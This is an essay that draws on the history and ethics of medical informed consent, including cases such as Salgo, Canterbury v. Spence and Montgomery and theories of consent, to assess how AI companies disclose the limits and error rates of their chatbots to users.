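# Telling AI Users About a System's Limits: What Patient Information and Health Literacy Research Show

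## How patients came to be informed, and what AI users are told

Patient information is the part of medicine that deals with telling people about their illness, their treatment options and what may go wrong. It took its present form in the second half of the twentieth century, when doctors in the United States, and later in much of Europe, stopped deciding for their patients and began to explain, ask permission and sometimes choose with them. Researchers have since tested how much patients take in and whether those who know more behave differently.

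Companies that offer AI systems to the public now have a similar job. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes fluent answers to almost any question, but some are wrong, and readers often cannot tell which. The companies mostly deal with this by displaying a short notice that the system can make mistakes.

Informing patients and informing AI users are both forms of disclosure, in which a party that knows more tells a party that knows less about risks, limits or options. Medicine started about half a century earlier, and much of its experience is with disclosures that were delivered as planned but not understood. The difficult question for anyone writing or judging a disclosure for AI users is whether information people do not understand changes what they do at all.

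### When doctors kept quiet

For most of the history of medicine, doctors told patients little. The habit goes back at least to Hippocrates, who advised physicians to work calmly, "concealing most things from the patient while you are attending to him" (quoted in the President's Commission's *Making Health Care Decisions*, 1982).

Cancer is the best documented case. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published a survey of 219 doctors in Chicago, 90% of whom said they generally did not tell patients they had cancer. Aljubran (2010), in *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients in Saudi Arabia*, cites Oken's figure along with two earlier ones. Of 442 Philadelphia doctors who answered a questionnaire in 1953, 31% said they always told patients the details of the diagnosis, and in a survey of 5,000 doctors in 1960 only 16% did. The questions and samples differed, so the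 three figures don't establish a trend, but in each survey only a minority of doctors said they routinely told patients the diagnosis.

According to CancerNetwork, doctors in this period believed they were choosing what was best for the patient, and took that to mean what was best medically. Interviewers for the American Cancer Society asked adults in 1948, 1955 and 1962 whether a doctor who finds cancer should tell the person, and 63%, 64% and 60% gave a clear yes. Aljubran takes these figures to mean that public and medical opinion were not far apart. That seems to understate the gap, since about six in ten of the public favoured telling patients and nine in ten of Oken's doctors generally avoided it.

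Doctors' stated preferences later reversed. Novack, Plumer and colleagues (1979), in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, gave the 1961 questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital, and 97% of the 264 who replied preferred to tell patients their diagnosis. The response rate was a poor 38%, and doctors who favoured openness may have been more likely to reply. But even if all 435 non-respondents had preferred concealment, more than a third of the staff would have favoured telling, compared with a tenth of respondents in 1961. Stated preferences therefore shifted even on the worst assumption, though neither survey observed what doctors did with their patients.

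In both the original survey and the repeat sixteen years later, doctors gave clinical experience as the main ground for their policy, even though the first group believed patients must not know and the second believed they must. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still relying on emotion-laden conviction rather than properly designed studies. The same caution applies to anyone who is sure, from experience, what AI users want to hear or can cope with.

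The reasons opinion changed are harder to establish. Aljubran lists the Nuremberg trials, which exposed experiments on people who had not consented, along with the American rights movements of the 1950s and 1960s and better cancer treatment, which meant doctors had something to offer when they gave patients bad news. *The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?* (2021), an essay on models of the doctor–patient relationship, is probably right to call the causes notoriously difficult to identify.

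The change did not happen everywhere. At a Riyadh hospital in 1984, researchers found that staff had used the word "cancer" with only 16% of patients, while 69% of the relatives and friends who came with them knew the diagnosis. When another group later asked 114 Saudi cancer patients, 113 wanted to know everything. It seems that people tend to guess wrong about what others want to be told, even within a family.

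### Courts, declarations and a commission

The legal duty to inform patients grew out of the law of battery. English common law had long treated unwanted touching as battery, even by a doctor, except in an emergency. A surgeon therefore needed the patient's permission, but to get it he had to do little more than name the procedure or describe it briefly. In 1914 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote, in the *Schloendorff* case, that every adult of sound mind has a right to determine what happens to his own body. Later courts often quoted the line, although the President's Commission notes that the patient lost and that the case did not concern how much information a patient needs.

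Information became part of consent with the case of Martin Salgo, a 55-year-old man with leg cramps and a suspected blockage in the aorta, the body's main artery. In January 1954, doctors at Stanford University's hospital in San Francisco injected a contrast fluid into his aorta so that the blockage would show on X-rays. Salgo woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralysed. The doctors admitted that they had not explained the details of the procedure or its possible dangers. In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957), which brought the phrase "informed consent" into American case law, the California Court of Appeal wrote that a physician is liable for withholding facts that a patient needs for "an intelligent consent". The court also allowed doctors some discretion in discussing risks with a frightened patient, so long as it was consistent with "the full disclosure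 of facts necessary to an informed consent".

The ruling did very little for Salgo, who had died by then. The court threw out the $213,355 award because the trial judge had misdirected the jury on a different point. Menon, Omar and colleagues, in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* (2024), a position paper that presents this history to computer scientists, attribute the ruling to the US Supreme Court and credit it with the requirement that patients understand what they hear. An intermediate state court actually decided the case, and its opinion deals with what the doctor discloses. The judges did not address whether the patient has to understand it.

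Another court took up the issue fifteen years later. In February 1959, the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old who had bad pain between his shoulder blades. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day, and some hours later he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that paralysis can follow about 1% of such operations, and that he thought it bad practice to tell patients this because it might deter them from surgery they needed. When Canterbury's mother had asked him by telephone whether the operation was serious, Spence had said it was no more serious than any other.

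In 1972, most American courts judged what a doctor had to disclose by what doctors customarily told patients. That year, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for the US capital, rejected this standard in *Canterbury v. Spence*. Judge Spottswood Robinson held that the law sets the duty, and that doctors must tell patients what they need to know to make a decision. Doctors also have to volunteer the information, since a patient may be too confused, overawed or ashamed to ask. The court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Spence had broken this duty.

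In the fifteenth footnote of that opinion, the judges explained that a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to convey enough information has met the duty to inform, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, does not fully grasp it. Elsewhere they remarked that only an exceptional patient could fail to follow a plain explanation at least roughly. They offered no evidence for this, and later research points the other way. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies of people in clinical trials and concluded that only a small minority understood the risks they had agreed to.

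Two state supreme courts ruled in a similar way to *Canterbury* the same year, but the trend did not last. During the malpractice insurance crisis of the mid-1970s, medical societies lobbied state legislatures, and some legislatures wrote the older standard into statute. By 1982, according to the President's Commission, 26 states went by professional custom and 9 by the patient's needs. Lawsuits over consent were rare, and figured in about 3% of the malpractice claims that insurers resolved over one year in 1975–76. Most patients encountered a consent form, which hospitals adopted as evidence in case of trouble. The Commission complained that such forms too often replaced the conversation they were supposed to record.

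Outside the courts, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Lisbon on the Rights of the Patients* (1981) set out the principle internationally. It lists six rights, including the right to accept or refuse treatment "after receiving adequate information". The declaration is not legally binding, and it opens by saying that physicians should follow their own conscience, but it made informing patients part of the profession's declared ethics across borders. The association's later *Declaration of Lisbon on the Rights of the Patient* went further, stating that the patient should clearly understand the purpose of a test or treatment.

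The US Congress charged the President's Commission with studying informed consent, and the Commission's October 1982 report remains the most useful document of the period. The commissioners wrote that valid consent is "a process of shared decisionmaking based upon mutual respect and participation", which takes more than reciting the contents of a form. They recommended no new federal regulation and did not expect the law to fix how doctors and patients talk to each other. Instead, they funded research, some of which produced uncomfortable findings.

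A polling firm interviewed 800 doctors and 1,250 members of the public by telephone, and both groups described extensive disclosure, good understanding and shared decisions. Researchers who observed the wards and a clinic of a university hospital, gathering information on almost 200 cases, rarely saw what the poll described. Disclosure could well be worse than average in teaching hospitals, where many doctors treat each patient and each may assume that another has explained things. But the commissioners thought surveys like this poll were known to overstate how much doctors disclose. In the same poll, 21% of the public said they did not know what informed consent meant, and only 9% of the doctors connected it with the patient making a choice.

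Another team studied patients who refused treatment, the outcome Spence had feared. It found that refusals usually resulted from too little information rather than too much. One modest change the Commission thought worth studying was to have patients say or write down what they understand the treatment to be. Clinicians now call the spoken version teach-back.

In 1990, US lawmakers passed the Patient Self-Determination Act, which required hospitals, nursing homes and similar institutions that take federal health insurance money to give adults written information, on admission, about their right under state law to refuse treatment and to leave instructions in case they later cannot speak for themselves. Staff also had to record whether each patient had left such instructions. In practice, this meant patients got a leaflet and a question at the admissions desk, often when they were preoccupied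 with other things.

In 1992 Finland passed Europe's first general law on patients' rights, the Act on the Status and Rights of Patients. It required staff to explain the patient's condition, the treatment alternatives and their effects, and to try to make the explanation understandable to the patient. The law also gave every care unit a patient ombudsman, so that people with a complaint could get help without filing a lawsuit.

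In 1997 the Canadian health researchers Cathy Charles, Amiram Gafni and Tim Whelan defined the phrase "shared decision making". They said it involves at least two people, the doctor and the patient, who give each other information, work towards agreement, and both accept the treatment they settle on. Their definition gave researchers specific things to look for when they listened to a consultation, so they could say when shared decision making was missing.

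British law was the last to change. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Lanarkshire, Scotland, in 1999. Her baby's shoulders got stuck, as happens in roughly one in ten vaginal births to mothers with diabetes, and her son was left with severe disabilities. Her obstetrician had not mentioned the risk, partly in the belief that women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled in her favour and made doctors' duty to inform depend on what the patient would find significant rather than on what responsible doctors would say. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, already asked for much the same in its guidance, so the judgment changed what doctors could defend in court more than what they should have been doing. The judges added that a doctor does not meet this duty by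 bombarding a patient with technical detail or by routinely demanding a signature.

### A right, a permission and a joint decision

This history involves several ideas that are easily confused. A woman with early breast cancer has a right to information, which means her doctors owe her the diagnosis and the outlook even if there is no treatment to decide on. Informed consent is her permission for one treatment, such as the removal of a breast, after someone has told her what it involves, what may go wrong and what else she could do. She accepts or refuses the treatment, but the surgeon may have chosen it. Shared decision making starts earlier, while the options are still open. For many such women, a smaller operation with radiotherapy gives about the same chance of survival as removing the breast. The surgeon provides the evidence on each option, but a good choice also depends on how the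 woman weighs keeping the breast against weeks of further treatment.

A patient can easily have information, give consent or share in a decision without doing the other two. For example, a patient who signs for the operation her surgeon recommends has consented without sharing in the decision, while someone reading her own records at home has information but hasn't been asked to consent to anything or help decide it.

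Users of AI systems mostly get a limited version of the right to information. They also click to accept terms of service, which resembles consent, but the click covers the whole product and comes before they have asked it anything. A user who gets an answer about a tenancy dispute or a drug dose decides alone whether to rely on it. This seems the deepest difference between AI use and medical care, and Menon and colleagues acknowledge it when they note that informed consent is rooted in a relationship between doctor and patient. The parallel they find is that the builders of an AI system know things about it that its users do not, much as physicians know things that patients do not.

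### Four ways of telling AI users about limits

Companies convey the limits of their systems in roughly four forms, which differ a good deal in what a user could do with them.

The most familiar notice is a general warning that the system can be wrong, usually in small type near the box where the user types. ChatGPT has long carried one that also advises users to check important information, and its competitors use nearly the same words. The warning stays the same whether the user asks about a recipe or an insulin dose, and whether the answer is right or wrong.

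A targeted disclosure states where, how often or for whom a system tends to fail. An example is "This assistant often gets page numbers wrong when it cites books." A company can write this only if it has tested the system on that kind of task and is willing to publish an unflattering result.

Uncertainty expressions, such as "I'm not sure about this date" or a stated probability of 70%, concern a single answer. They help only if they are calibrated, which means that about 70% of the answers the system marks as 70% likely turn out to be right. If a system sounds equally sure of every answer, or hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones are less reliable.

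Finally, developers publish technical documents called system cards with their major models. These reports often run past a hundred pages and describe how the company tested the model, how it scored and what went wrong. They contain far more about limits than the other forms put together. Researchers, journalists and officials read them, but probably few ordinary users do. The closest medical equivalent is probably the package insert that comes with a drug. One difference, as Menon and colleagues point out, is that US regulators review such texts for the highest-risk medical products before those products go on sale.

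The way a system's limits are disclosed can change how many errors a user catches. In a hypothetical example, a system gives a user 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and she has time to check 20. If she has only a general warning and no expertise, she may as well pick at random, and she will catch 2 errors on average. Suppose instead that the company has disclosed that the system is weak on legal citations. If 20 of the answers contain legal citations, including 6 of the wrong ones, she can check those 20 and catch 6 errors. If the system instead marks 15 answers as doubtful, including 7 of the wrong ones, she can catch 7 errors and still have time to check 5 more answers. However, the other 3 errors now look safer than before because they are unmarked.

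Menon and colleagues argue that informed consent is a better model for explaining a particular AI output than for explaining a whole system. They are writing about how a system reached an answer, not how often its answers are wrong, so their argument applies only partly to warnings about a system's limits. Still, it suggests that the comparison with medical consent fits general warnings, the kind users see most often, least well.

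### From message to action

Psychologists who study warnings on ladders, medicines and machinery have long thought that a warning must pass through several stages before it can prevent an accident. In the best-known model, which Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed in the 1990s, the message moves from its source through attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behaviour, and it can fail at any stage. A shorter sequence is enough for AI users. The company gives the message, and the user notices it, understands it, believes that it applies to her and acts on it, for example by verifying the answer, which means checking it against another source.

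The losses multiply. The figures below are again invented, for 100 users who all have the same warning on their screens.

| Link in the chain | Users left | Share of the previous group |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives the message | 100 | – |
| They notice it | 60 | 60% |
| They understand it | 30 | 50% |
| They think it applies to them | 15 | 50% |
| They act on it | 5 | 33% |

At least half of the users who reach each step get past it, except at the last step, where a third do. About 5% therefore get past every step (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.33). A company that reported only the top row could truthfully claim to have warned everybody, and *Canterbury*'s footnote would support the company, since the duty there is only to make a reasonable effort to inform.

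The arithmetic also suggests where effort might help most. If the company makes the warning impossible to overlook, so that all 100 users notice it, and the later shares stay the same, the number who act rises from 5 to about 8. If it instead rewrites the text so that everyone who notices the warning understands it, 10 act. The later shares may well change, though. A warning that blocks the screen gets noticed, but it may also annoy people so much that fewer of them believe it applies to them.

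Five in a hundred is not necessarily a bad result, either. If those five were the only people who received wrong answers, the warning worked perfectly. If all five received correct answers, they wasted some time, and the people with wrong answers went ahead regardless. Counting the users who act is not enough to tell these cases apart.

All of this assumes that people check an answer only after going through every step in the chain, which may not be true. People also check out of habit, because a colleague does, or because the software puts a source next to each claim and looking is easy. The vague unease left by a half-read warning might prompt checking as effectively as understanding it would. Suppose that one in ten of the 70 users who did not understand the message checks the answer anyway. That adds 7 people to the 5 who followed the chain, for a total of 12. The rewrite that doubled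 the number following the chain from 5 to 10 would then raise the total only from 12 to 14, because it also shrinks the group who don't understand. If people behave like that, a company would do better to spend its money on making answers easy to check than on rewording the warning.

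## Deciding what a disclosure is for

If 14 out of 100 users check an answer, whether that is a good result depends on what the company wanted its warning to do. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines, with a line underneath saying that answers may be wrong. The chain can't tell whether the line works until it decides what the line is for. There are at least five possible purposes, and the same line can succeed at one and fail at another.

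### Five purposes and how to test for them

A company may disclose limits simply out of respect for people who have a choice to make. Menon and colleagues base their first lesson from medicine on this idea, arguing that explaining a decision to people treats them as capable of weighing it, and that this has value in itself. Such a disclosure succeeds if customers had the information they would want, in a form they could use, before they relied on an answer, whatever they did next. If a mother learns that a pharmacy's chatbot is weak on children's doses and asks it about her son's cough syrup anyway, the pharmacy has still respected her choice.

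Other disclosures are meant to get permission for something that would wrong the person without it, such as surgery. They succeed if the permission is valid, which requires at least that the person knew what she was allowing and could have refused. The pharmacy may need permission to keep a record of a user's medical questions, but it hardly needs permission to answer them, since words on a screen don't intrude on anybody. It does need permission once the software acts on her behalf, for example by ordering a repeat prescription. Anyone who treats a warning about mistakes as a form of consent should be able to name the act the user is permitting, but often there is no such act.

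If a disclosure is meant to make use safer, its evaluation should count harm or, failing that, how many people act on wrong answers, and compare the result with that of similar people who saw no warning. Understanding the warning matters here only as a means to safer use. The disclosure has worked if a customer who gets a wrong answer phones the pharmacist out of vague unease, but not if the customer takes the wrong dose despite being able to recite the warning.

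A disclosure can also shift blame. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, observed that institutions and professionals increasingly see informed consent as protection against accusations and lawsuits. For this purpose, the line under the chatbot works if a court or regulator accepts that customers had fair warning. Nobody has to read it, as long as the pharmacy can prove it was on the screen. This doesn't settle whether a warning should excuse a poor system.

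Lastly, having to disclose a weakness may push a company to fix it. Menon and colleagues suggest that a developer who knows an explanation will be due might choose the easier to explain of two comparable designs. The pharmacy manager who has to publish that her chatbot confuses two drugs with similar names may well fix the problem first. A disclosure meant to have this effect succeeds if the system improves once the duty applies. Somebody with influence, such as a journalist, a regulator or a competitor, has to read it, even if customers don't. A general warning is useless for this purpose because it is equally true of good and bad systems and takes no effort to publish.

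One text can rarely do all of this. A complete list of known faults would put pressure on the developers and satisfy the lawyers, but it would make it hard for the mother to find the line about children's doses that she needs. Some medical writers have proposed separate forms for separate purposes for much the same reason. A company could likewise put a short message on the screen and a long document elsewhere, but it would then have to judge each by how well it serves its own purpose.

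### Whether a yes without understanding counts

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much a person must understand for consent to be valid. On what they call the standard view, doctors and researchers must disclose certain facts because consent is valid only if the person understands those facts. But many people don't. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, cite a study of American cancer patients in clinical trials in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment being tested was already proven to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. If the standard view is right, much medical research goes ahead without valid consent. Most people would call that a serious wrong, yet the reaction has been muted and the research continues.

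The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, argued that "informed consent" has two meanings. In the first, which they call autonomous authorization, a patient intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. The second meaning is any consent that satisfies the institution's rules, whether or not the patient autonomously authorized anything.

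Autonomous authorization and legally valid consent can each occur without the other. In one example, Carol, who is nineteen, gives a kidney to her twin sister after a car crash. She has expected this for years and talks it through with the transplant team, so her authorization is about as autonomous as it could be. But her state doesn't let anyone under 21 consent to surgery, so her consent isn't legally valid. A North Carolina statute allowed the reverse. It made a signed form valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the actual patient had not.

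On this account, a patient needs understanding but not necessarily disclosure. A surgeon who needs an operation herself can give informed consent without anyone explaining the procedure to her. Likewise, an engineer who knows exactly how chatbots fail is well informed even if she ignores the warning under one. Users who neither read the warning nor know about the problem have at most met the institution's rules by clicking to accept the terms. Faden and Beauchamp would hesitate to call even that informed consent, since they reserve the term for medicine and research. But they hold that autonomous authorization is the moral benchmark for the rules, and that anyone who defends laxer rules has to justify them.

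Faden and Beauchamp compare sets of consent rules rather than setting a percentage of patients who must understand. One set is better than another, other things being equal, if it leads to more consents with real understanding, turns away fewer people who do understand and lets through fewer who don't. This can be hard to apply. Suppose 100 people have to tick a box before using a medical chatbot. All of them get in, but only 40 understand its limits. The company then adds a short explanation and a quiz. Now 50 people understand, of whom 45 pass, and 5 others pass by guessing. The number who get in with understanding has risen from 40 to 45, and the number who get in without it has dropped from 60 to 5. But the quiz also shuts out 5 people who understood, while the box shut out nobody. Faden and Beauchamp's test doesn't rank the two, so the company has to decide how bad it is to turn those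 5 away.

O'Neill doubts that the point of consent is autonomy. She notes that consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices as much as independent ones, and that what they really provide is reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. She and Neil Manson developed this argument in the book *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*. Lerner (2008) explains in *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* that they treat consent as a waiver. People have an obligation not to cut each other, and a patient who agrees to surgery waives it for that operation. How much she needs to know depends on what she is waiving, so open-heart surgery calls for a different standard from taking a pulse. Manson and O'Neill also reject the picture of information as something that flows through a pipe from doctor to patient, because patients doubt and misunderstand what they hear and draw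 their own conclusions.

O'Neill recommends giving patients a limited amount of accurate information, with an easy way to get more and, where possible, to change their minds. A patient who doesn't seek more has judged that the initial information was enough. The same is true of an AI user who reads a short notice and doesn't follow the link to the details, but not of one who never saw the notice. A general warning with no further details available is also inadequate, because a user who wants to know how often the system gets doses wrong has nowhere to look.

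O'Neill also argues that agreeing to one description of an act doesn't commit a person to everything that follows from it. At Alder Hey, a hospital in Liverpool, parents had agreed to the removal of tissue from their dead children and later learned that doctors had taken whole organs. Organs consist of tissue, but she thinks the parents were right that they had not consented. By the same logic, a user who accepts that a chatbot "can make mistakes" hasn't accepted that it may invent a court case and cite it in detail.

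The waiver account is incomplete, however, because it is hard to explain why only the patient may waive the obligation without bringing back some respect for her choices, which is roughly what autonomy was supposed to mean.

Gopal Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, attacks the standard view more directly. He argues that it mistakes an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard and makes researchers wholly responsible for participants' understanding. As Bromwich (2014) sets out his argument in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, a strict comprehension requirement would put valuable research at risk, so it needs a strong justification. The obvious justification is that understanding a trial lets people protect their own interests. But some trials have passed independent ethics review, are beyond the earliest phase of testing and offer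 participants a good balance of risk and benefit, even counting only the benefit to them. Participants' interests are already protected in these trials, so Sreenivasan thinks they can validly consent while mistaken about that balance.

Bromwich replies that hardly any trials fit this description. Even a comparison of two accepted treatments usually involves extra blood tests, scans or biopsies, which add risk without helping the patient. The few studies that do fit, such as reviews of ordinary care, are directed at the patients' wellbeing, so patients who believe this aren't making the mistake that Sreenivasan set out to excuse. Her objection looks sound, but she credits him with separating the duty to disclose from any duty to make sure people understand.

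Sreenivasan later made a different argument in a talk, the University of Oxford's *Waiver or Understanding*. He imagines a dying patient whose last chance is a clinical trial. She trusts her doctor and has decided to join, but she fears that the details of the risks will scare her off, so she asks not to hear them. Many legal systems let patients waive such information. But if valid consent requires understanding those details, she can't join the trial without hearing them. Anyone who wants to let her join anyway has to give up part of the comprehension requirement.

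Neither argument does much to defend the typical unread AI warning. Users' ignorance is less worrying when someone independent has checked that the product is good for them, but nobody has done that for most of what people ask a general chatbot. And unlike the dying patient, who knows what she is declining to hear, a user who scrolls past a warning in grey type usually doesn't know what they are skipping.

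Millum and Bromwich go furthest in separating what people must be told from what they must understand. They describe a researcher who knows that a drug has two risks, tells a participant about both, and adds that there may be unknown ones. In a second version, she also knows of a third risk but doesn't mention it. The participant understands the same things in both versions, yet his consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second, so the problem can't be a gap in his understanding. Millum and Bromwich attribute it to illegitimate control, because the researcher steers his decision by withholding relevant information.

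They derive two separate requirements from this. The researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to the decision, and judges that the participant would reasonably expect to hear it. The participant only has to understand that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting, and doesn't have to understand the risks.

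Millum and Bromwich imagine a patient, Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial of an experimental brain implant. Billy realises that surgeons will open his skull, so his consent may well be valid. They still think it would be wrong to enrol him, because researchers also have some duty to help people decide well, and this duty grows with the stakes.

This account is lenient towards users and quite hard on companies. A person who types a question into a chatbot knows what she is doing, and skipping the warning doesn't make her use of it less valid. But a company that knows its system often gets drug interactions wrong, and discloses only that the system can make mistakes, looks a lot like the researcher who kept quiet about the third risk. Millum and Bromwich add that researchers risk the same illegitimate control if they keep using communication methods they know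 fail when better ones are available. A company that knows from its own data that nobody reads its warning is in that position too. Not testing the system doesn't excuse a company either, because an ignorant researcher doesn't control anyone's decision but still fails in a separate duty to know her field.

Gutmann Koch (2024) would move the law in the opposite direction and make doctors responsible for ensuring that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. An unread warning would not meet that standard, however prominent it is. The worry is that if no affordable procedure gets everyone to understand, a strict rule will keep people away from treatments, or tools, that would have helped them.

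Of these accounts, Millum and Bromwich's seems the most useful for AI, mainly because companies can do what it requires, which is to say what they know in a form people can follow. It is weakest on Billy's case, where Millum and Bromwich call his consent valid but forbid the surgeons to act on it. That comes close to saying the consent wasn't good enough, and a critic could fairly say the difference is only one of wording. The label hardly matters to someone writing a disclosure, because on either view somebody has to find out before the operation starts whether Billy understood.

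### Attempts to borrow the medical model

Menon and colleagues offer five lessons for AI. Besides the argument from dignity, they note that doctors select what to tell patients and, under the American Medical Association's ethics code, should fit it to what a patient can take in. AI developers could likewise write different explanations for different audiences, with more detail where the risk is higher. Menon and colleagues also advise regular revision, because ideas of good disclosure change, and point out that the first American rules on consent in research stayed in force for forty years. Because bad communication can damage trust in medicine as a whole, they want AI companies to explain their systems routinely, not only after something goes wrong.

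The last lesson from Menon and colleagues, probably the most valuable for AI, is about rules and norms. Everyone on the research team, which includes clinicians and medical sociologists, has filled out a long consent form at the dentist's without reading it, yet such forms satisfy the rule. They argue that disclosure remains meaningful in medicine because senior doctors correct trainees and doctors who don't respect patients lose standing among their colleagues. Software developers have no comparable institutions. Menon and colleagues therefore suggest that outside bodies demand evidence that users understand an explanation, something medicine has mostly checked informally.

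The paper has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It calls informed consent an imperfect match for AI and doesn't propose copying it. The team drew its lessons from discussion and from reading laws, guidelines and history, and didn't test them on users. The paper also maintains that acknowledging a risk has benefits in itself, even if some companies comply only nominally. That is plausible when a doctor tells a patient in person that an operation might go wrong, but harder to believe when a company shows everybody the same sentence.

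They observe that patients tend to ask what a mammogram can miss, or how often it raises a false alarm, after a bad result, but may ask nothing after a clear one. AI users probably do the same, which makes the observation more worrying than they seem to realise. Someone who has just received a plausible and welcome answer has little reason to wonder about the system's limits, yet over-reliance is a particular danger at that moment.

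A separate debate concerns patients whose doctors use AI. The US government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights includes a right to notice and explanation, but Hurley, Lang and Kostick-Quenet (2025), in *Patient Consent and The Right to Notice and Explanation of AI Systems*, found it unclear what this right is meant to achieve in health care. They propose three functions: to notify patients about their care, to educate them and promote trust, and to meet the standards for informed consent. These overlap with respect and permission, but promoting trust is an awkward goal for a disclosure of limits. A notice that made patients more confident in an unreliable system would meet that goal but leave them less safe.

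People debating disclosure sometimes seem to have different purposes in mind. In the focus groups behind *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), patient advocates and ethicists mostly wanted doctors to tell patients when they use AI, while physicians feared overwhelming patients and adding paperwork. One bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for the type of suture they use. That is a good objection to asking for permission, but a weaker one to simply telling patients. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* (2025) roughly agrees, arguing that doctors should be open with patients about AI although there is no precedent for asking permission before using a technology.

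Writers also have to decide how much to explain about how the system works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) collects arguments on both sides. One is that informed consent has never required patients to understand how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits. People rely on package inserts when they take drugs whose chemistry they don't understand. The same standard seems right for disclosures of limits. A user needs to know that a chatbot gets children's doses wrong, but doesn't need to know why. This also makes the disclosure easier to write.

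### Patient and AI user, point by point

Doctors owe a duty of care to each patient, and they can notice when a patient stops paying attention. Companies owe their users some duties under consumer and product law, but nobody at the company is watching the person who has just asked about her heart medication. This difference considerably weakens the comparison between medical disclosure and AI warnings. Medical disclosure can be rather poor without causing disaster, because doctors also have a duty to recommend sensible treatment. An AI warning often has no such backing, so even if patients come to little harm with a patchy understanding, the same may not be true of AI users.

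A patient can also ask questions, at least in principle. A chatbot user can do so at any hour and without embarrassment, but the replies come from the system whose reliability is in doubt. This difference is smaller than it looks because many patients are too confused or overawed to ask, as the judges in *Canterbury* recognised, and because software can also ask its users questions. The difference is a much stronger argument against fixed warnings than against disclosure to AI users in general.

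Patient education is a better precedent for AI than surgical consent, which concerns one defined decision, whereas people use AI every day. Jerry Canterbury faced a 1% risk of paralysis once. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day gets 3,650 answers a year, and if 2% are wrong, that makes 73 errors, most of them probably trivial. There is no single moment for her to consent, and she may have seen the sign-up notice months before a serious error occurs. This is a severe problem for disclosures modeled on the surgical consent form. People with diabetes also make daily decisions, sometimes adjusting their insulin several times a day, and clinics prepare them by teaching them, which a signature couldn't do.

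Patients can often compare the known outcomes of their options, as when a woman with early breast cancer compares the survival rates for two operations. To make a similar comparison, a chatbot user would need to know how often she would go wrong with a search engine, a friend or her own guess, and probably nobody has measured that for her particular question. The lack of comparison data matters a good deal if the disclosure is meant to help her decide whether to use AI, but much less if it is meant to help her use AI more safely, because then she mainly needs to know which answers to check.

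The freedom to refuse also varies. Informed consent gives a single non-expert a veto over the opinion of many experts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* puts it. Someone using a chatbot at home can refuse even more easily, by closing the window. An employee whose firm has switched to an AI tool may be unable to refuse. For patients, *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (2025) proposes a right to choose human-only review without penalty. If people have no way to refuse, a notice may inform them, but it can't obtain their permission.

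A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight and keep the name, whereas a drug stays the same molecule. A disclosure that was accurate in March may be inaccurate by June, and so may a user's own sense of what the system gets wrong. Figures about AI therefore go out of date much faster than figures about surgical operations. The methods for testing disclosures stay useful longer, because a company can use the same test of readers' understanding for any model, though it has to repeat the test more often.

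The comparison hardly weakens when we consider who gains from the disclosure. Surgeons and hospitals may earn money from operations, and doctors usually argue for the treatment they recommend. AI companies earn money when people use their systems, and they too benefit from being able to prove that they gave a warning. Both have reason to prefer wording that protects them in court and puts nobody off. The pharmacy manager could ask who would object if the line under the chatbot were removed. If only the legal department would, the line's purpose is to shift blame, and she shouldn't expect it to make anyone safer.

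## Choosing which limits of an AI system to disclose

Suppose the pharmacy manager wants the notice under her chatbot to make customers safer. Her testers have listed forty faults, from wrong doses for children to clumsy French, but the page has room for only two or three sentences. Doctors face a similar problem, since most operations have more possible complications than a patient could usefully hear about. Courts have developed three tests of what a doctor has to mention, and the manager would choose different faults under each.

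### Three tests of what to tell

The oldest test of what doctors must disclose is professional custom. In 1960 the Kansas Supreme Court held that they must disclose what a reasonable practitioner would in similar circumstances. The second test, from *Canterbury*, requires them to disclose material information, meaning whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant when deciding. American states divide about evenly between the two, according to *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020).

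Under a third test, a doctor must disclose what the particular patient would want to know. Few courts rely on this test alone, but the UK Supreme Court added it to the reasonable-patient test in *Montgomery*. A small risk of a numb fingertip may matter little to most patients, but a surgeon who knows that her patient plays the violin has to mention it.

According to Cohen, a patient in the United States who sues over a missing disclosure can win only if the undisclosed risk came about and the patient, or a prudent person in the same position, would likely have decided differently if told. Courts therefore see only the omissions that ended in injury. Someone writing a disclosure will probably find these tests more useful as questions to ask about a draft than as a way to predict who will win in court.

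Custom barely helps the pharmacy manager decide which limits to disclose. Other companies say that their chatbots can make mistakes, so she passes the test by saying the same. Doctors face a related problem, according to Cohen, because a new technology has no settled custom and whatever its first users happen to do may become the standard.

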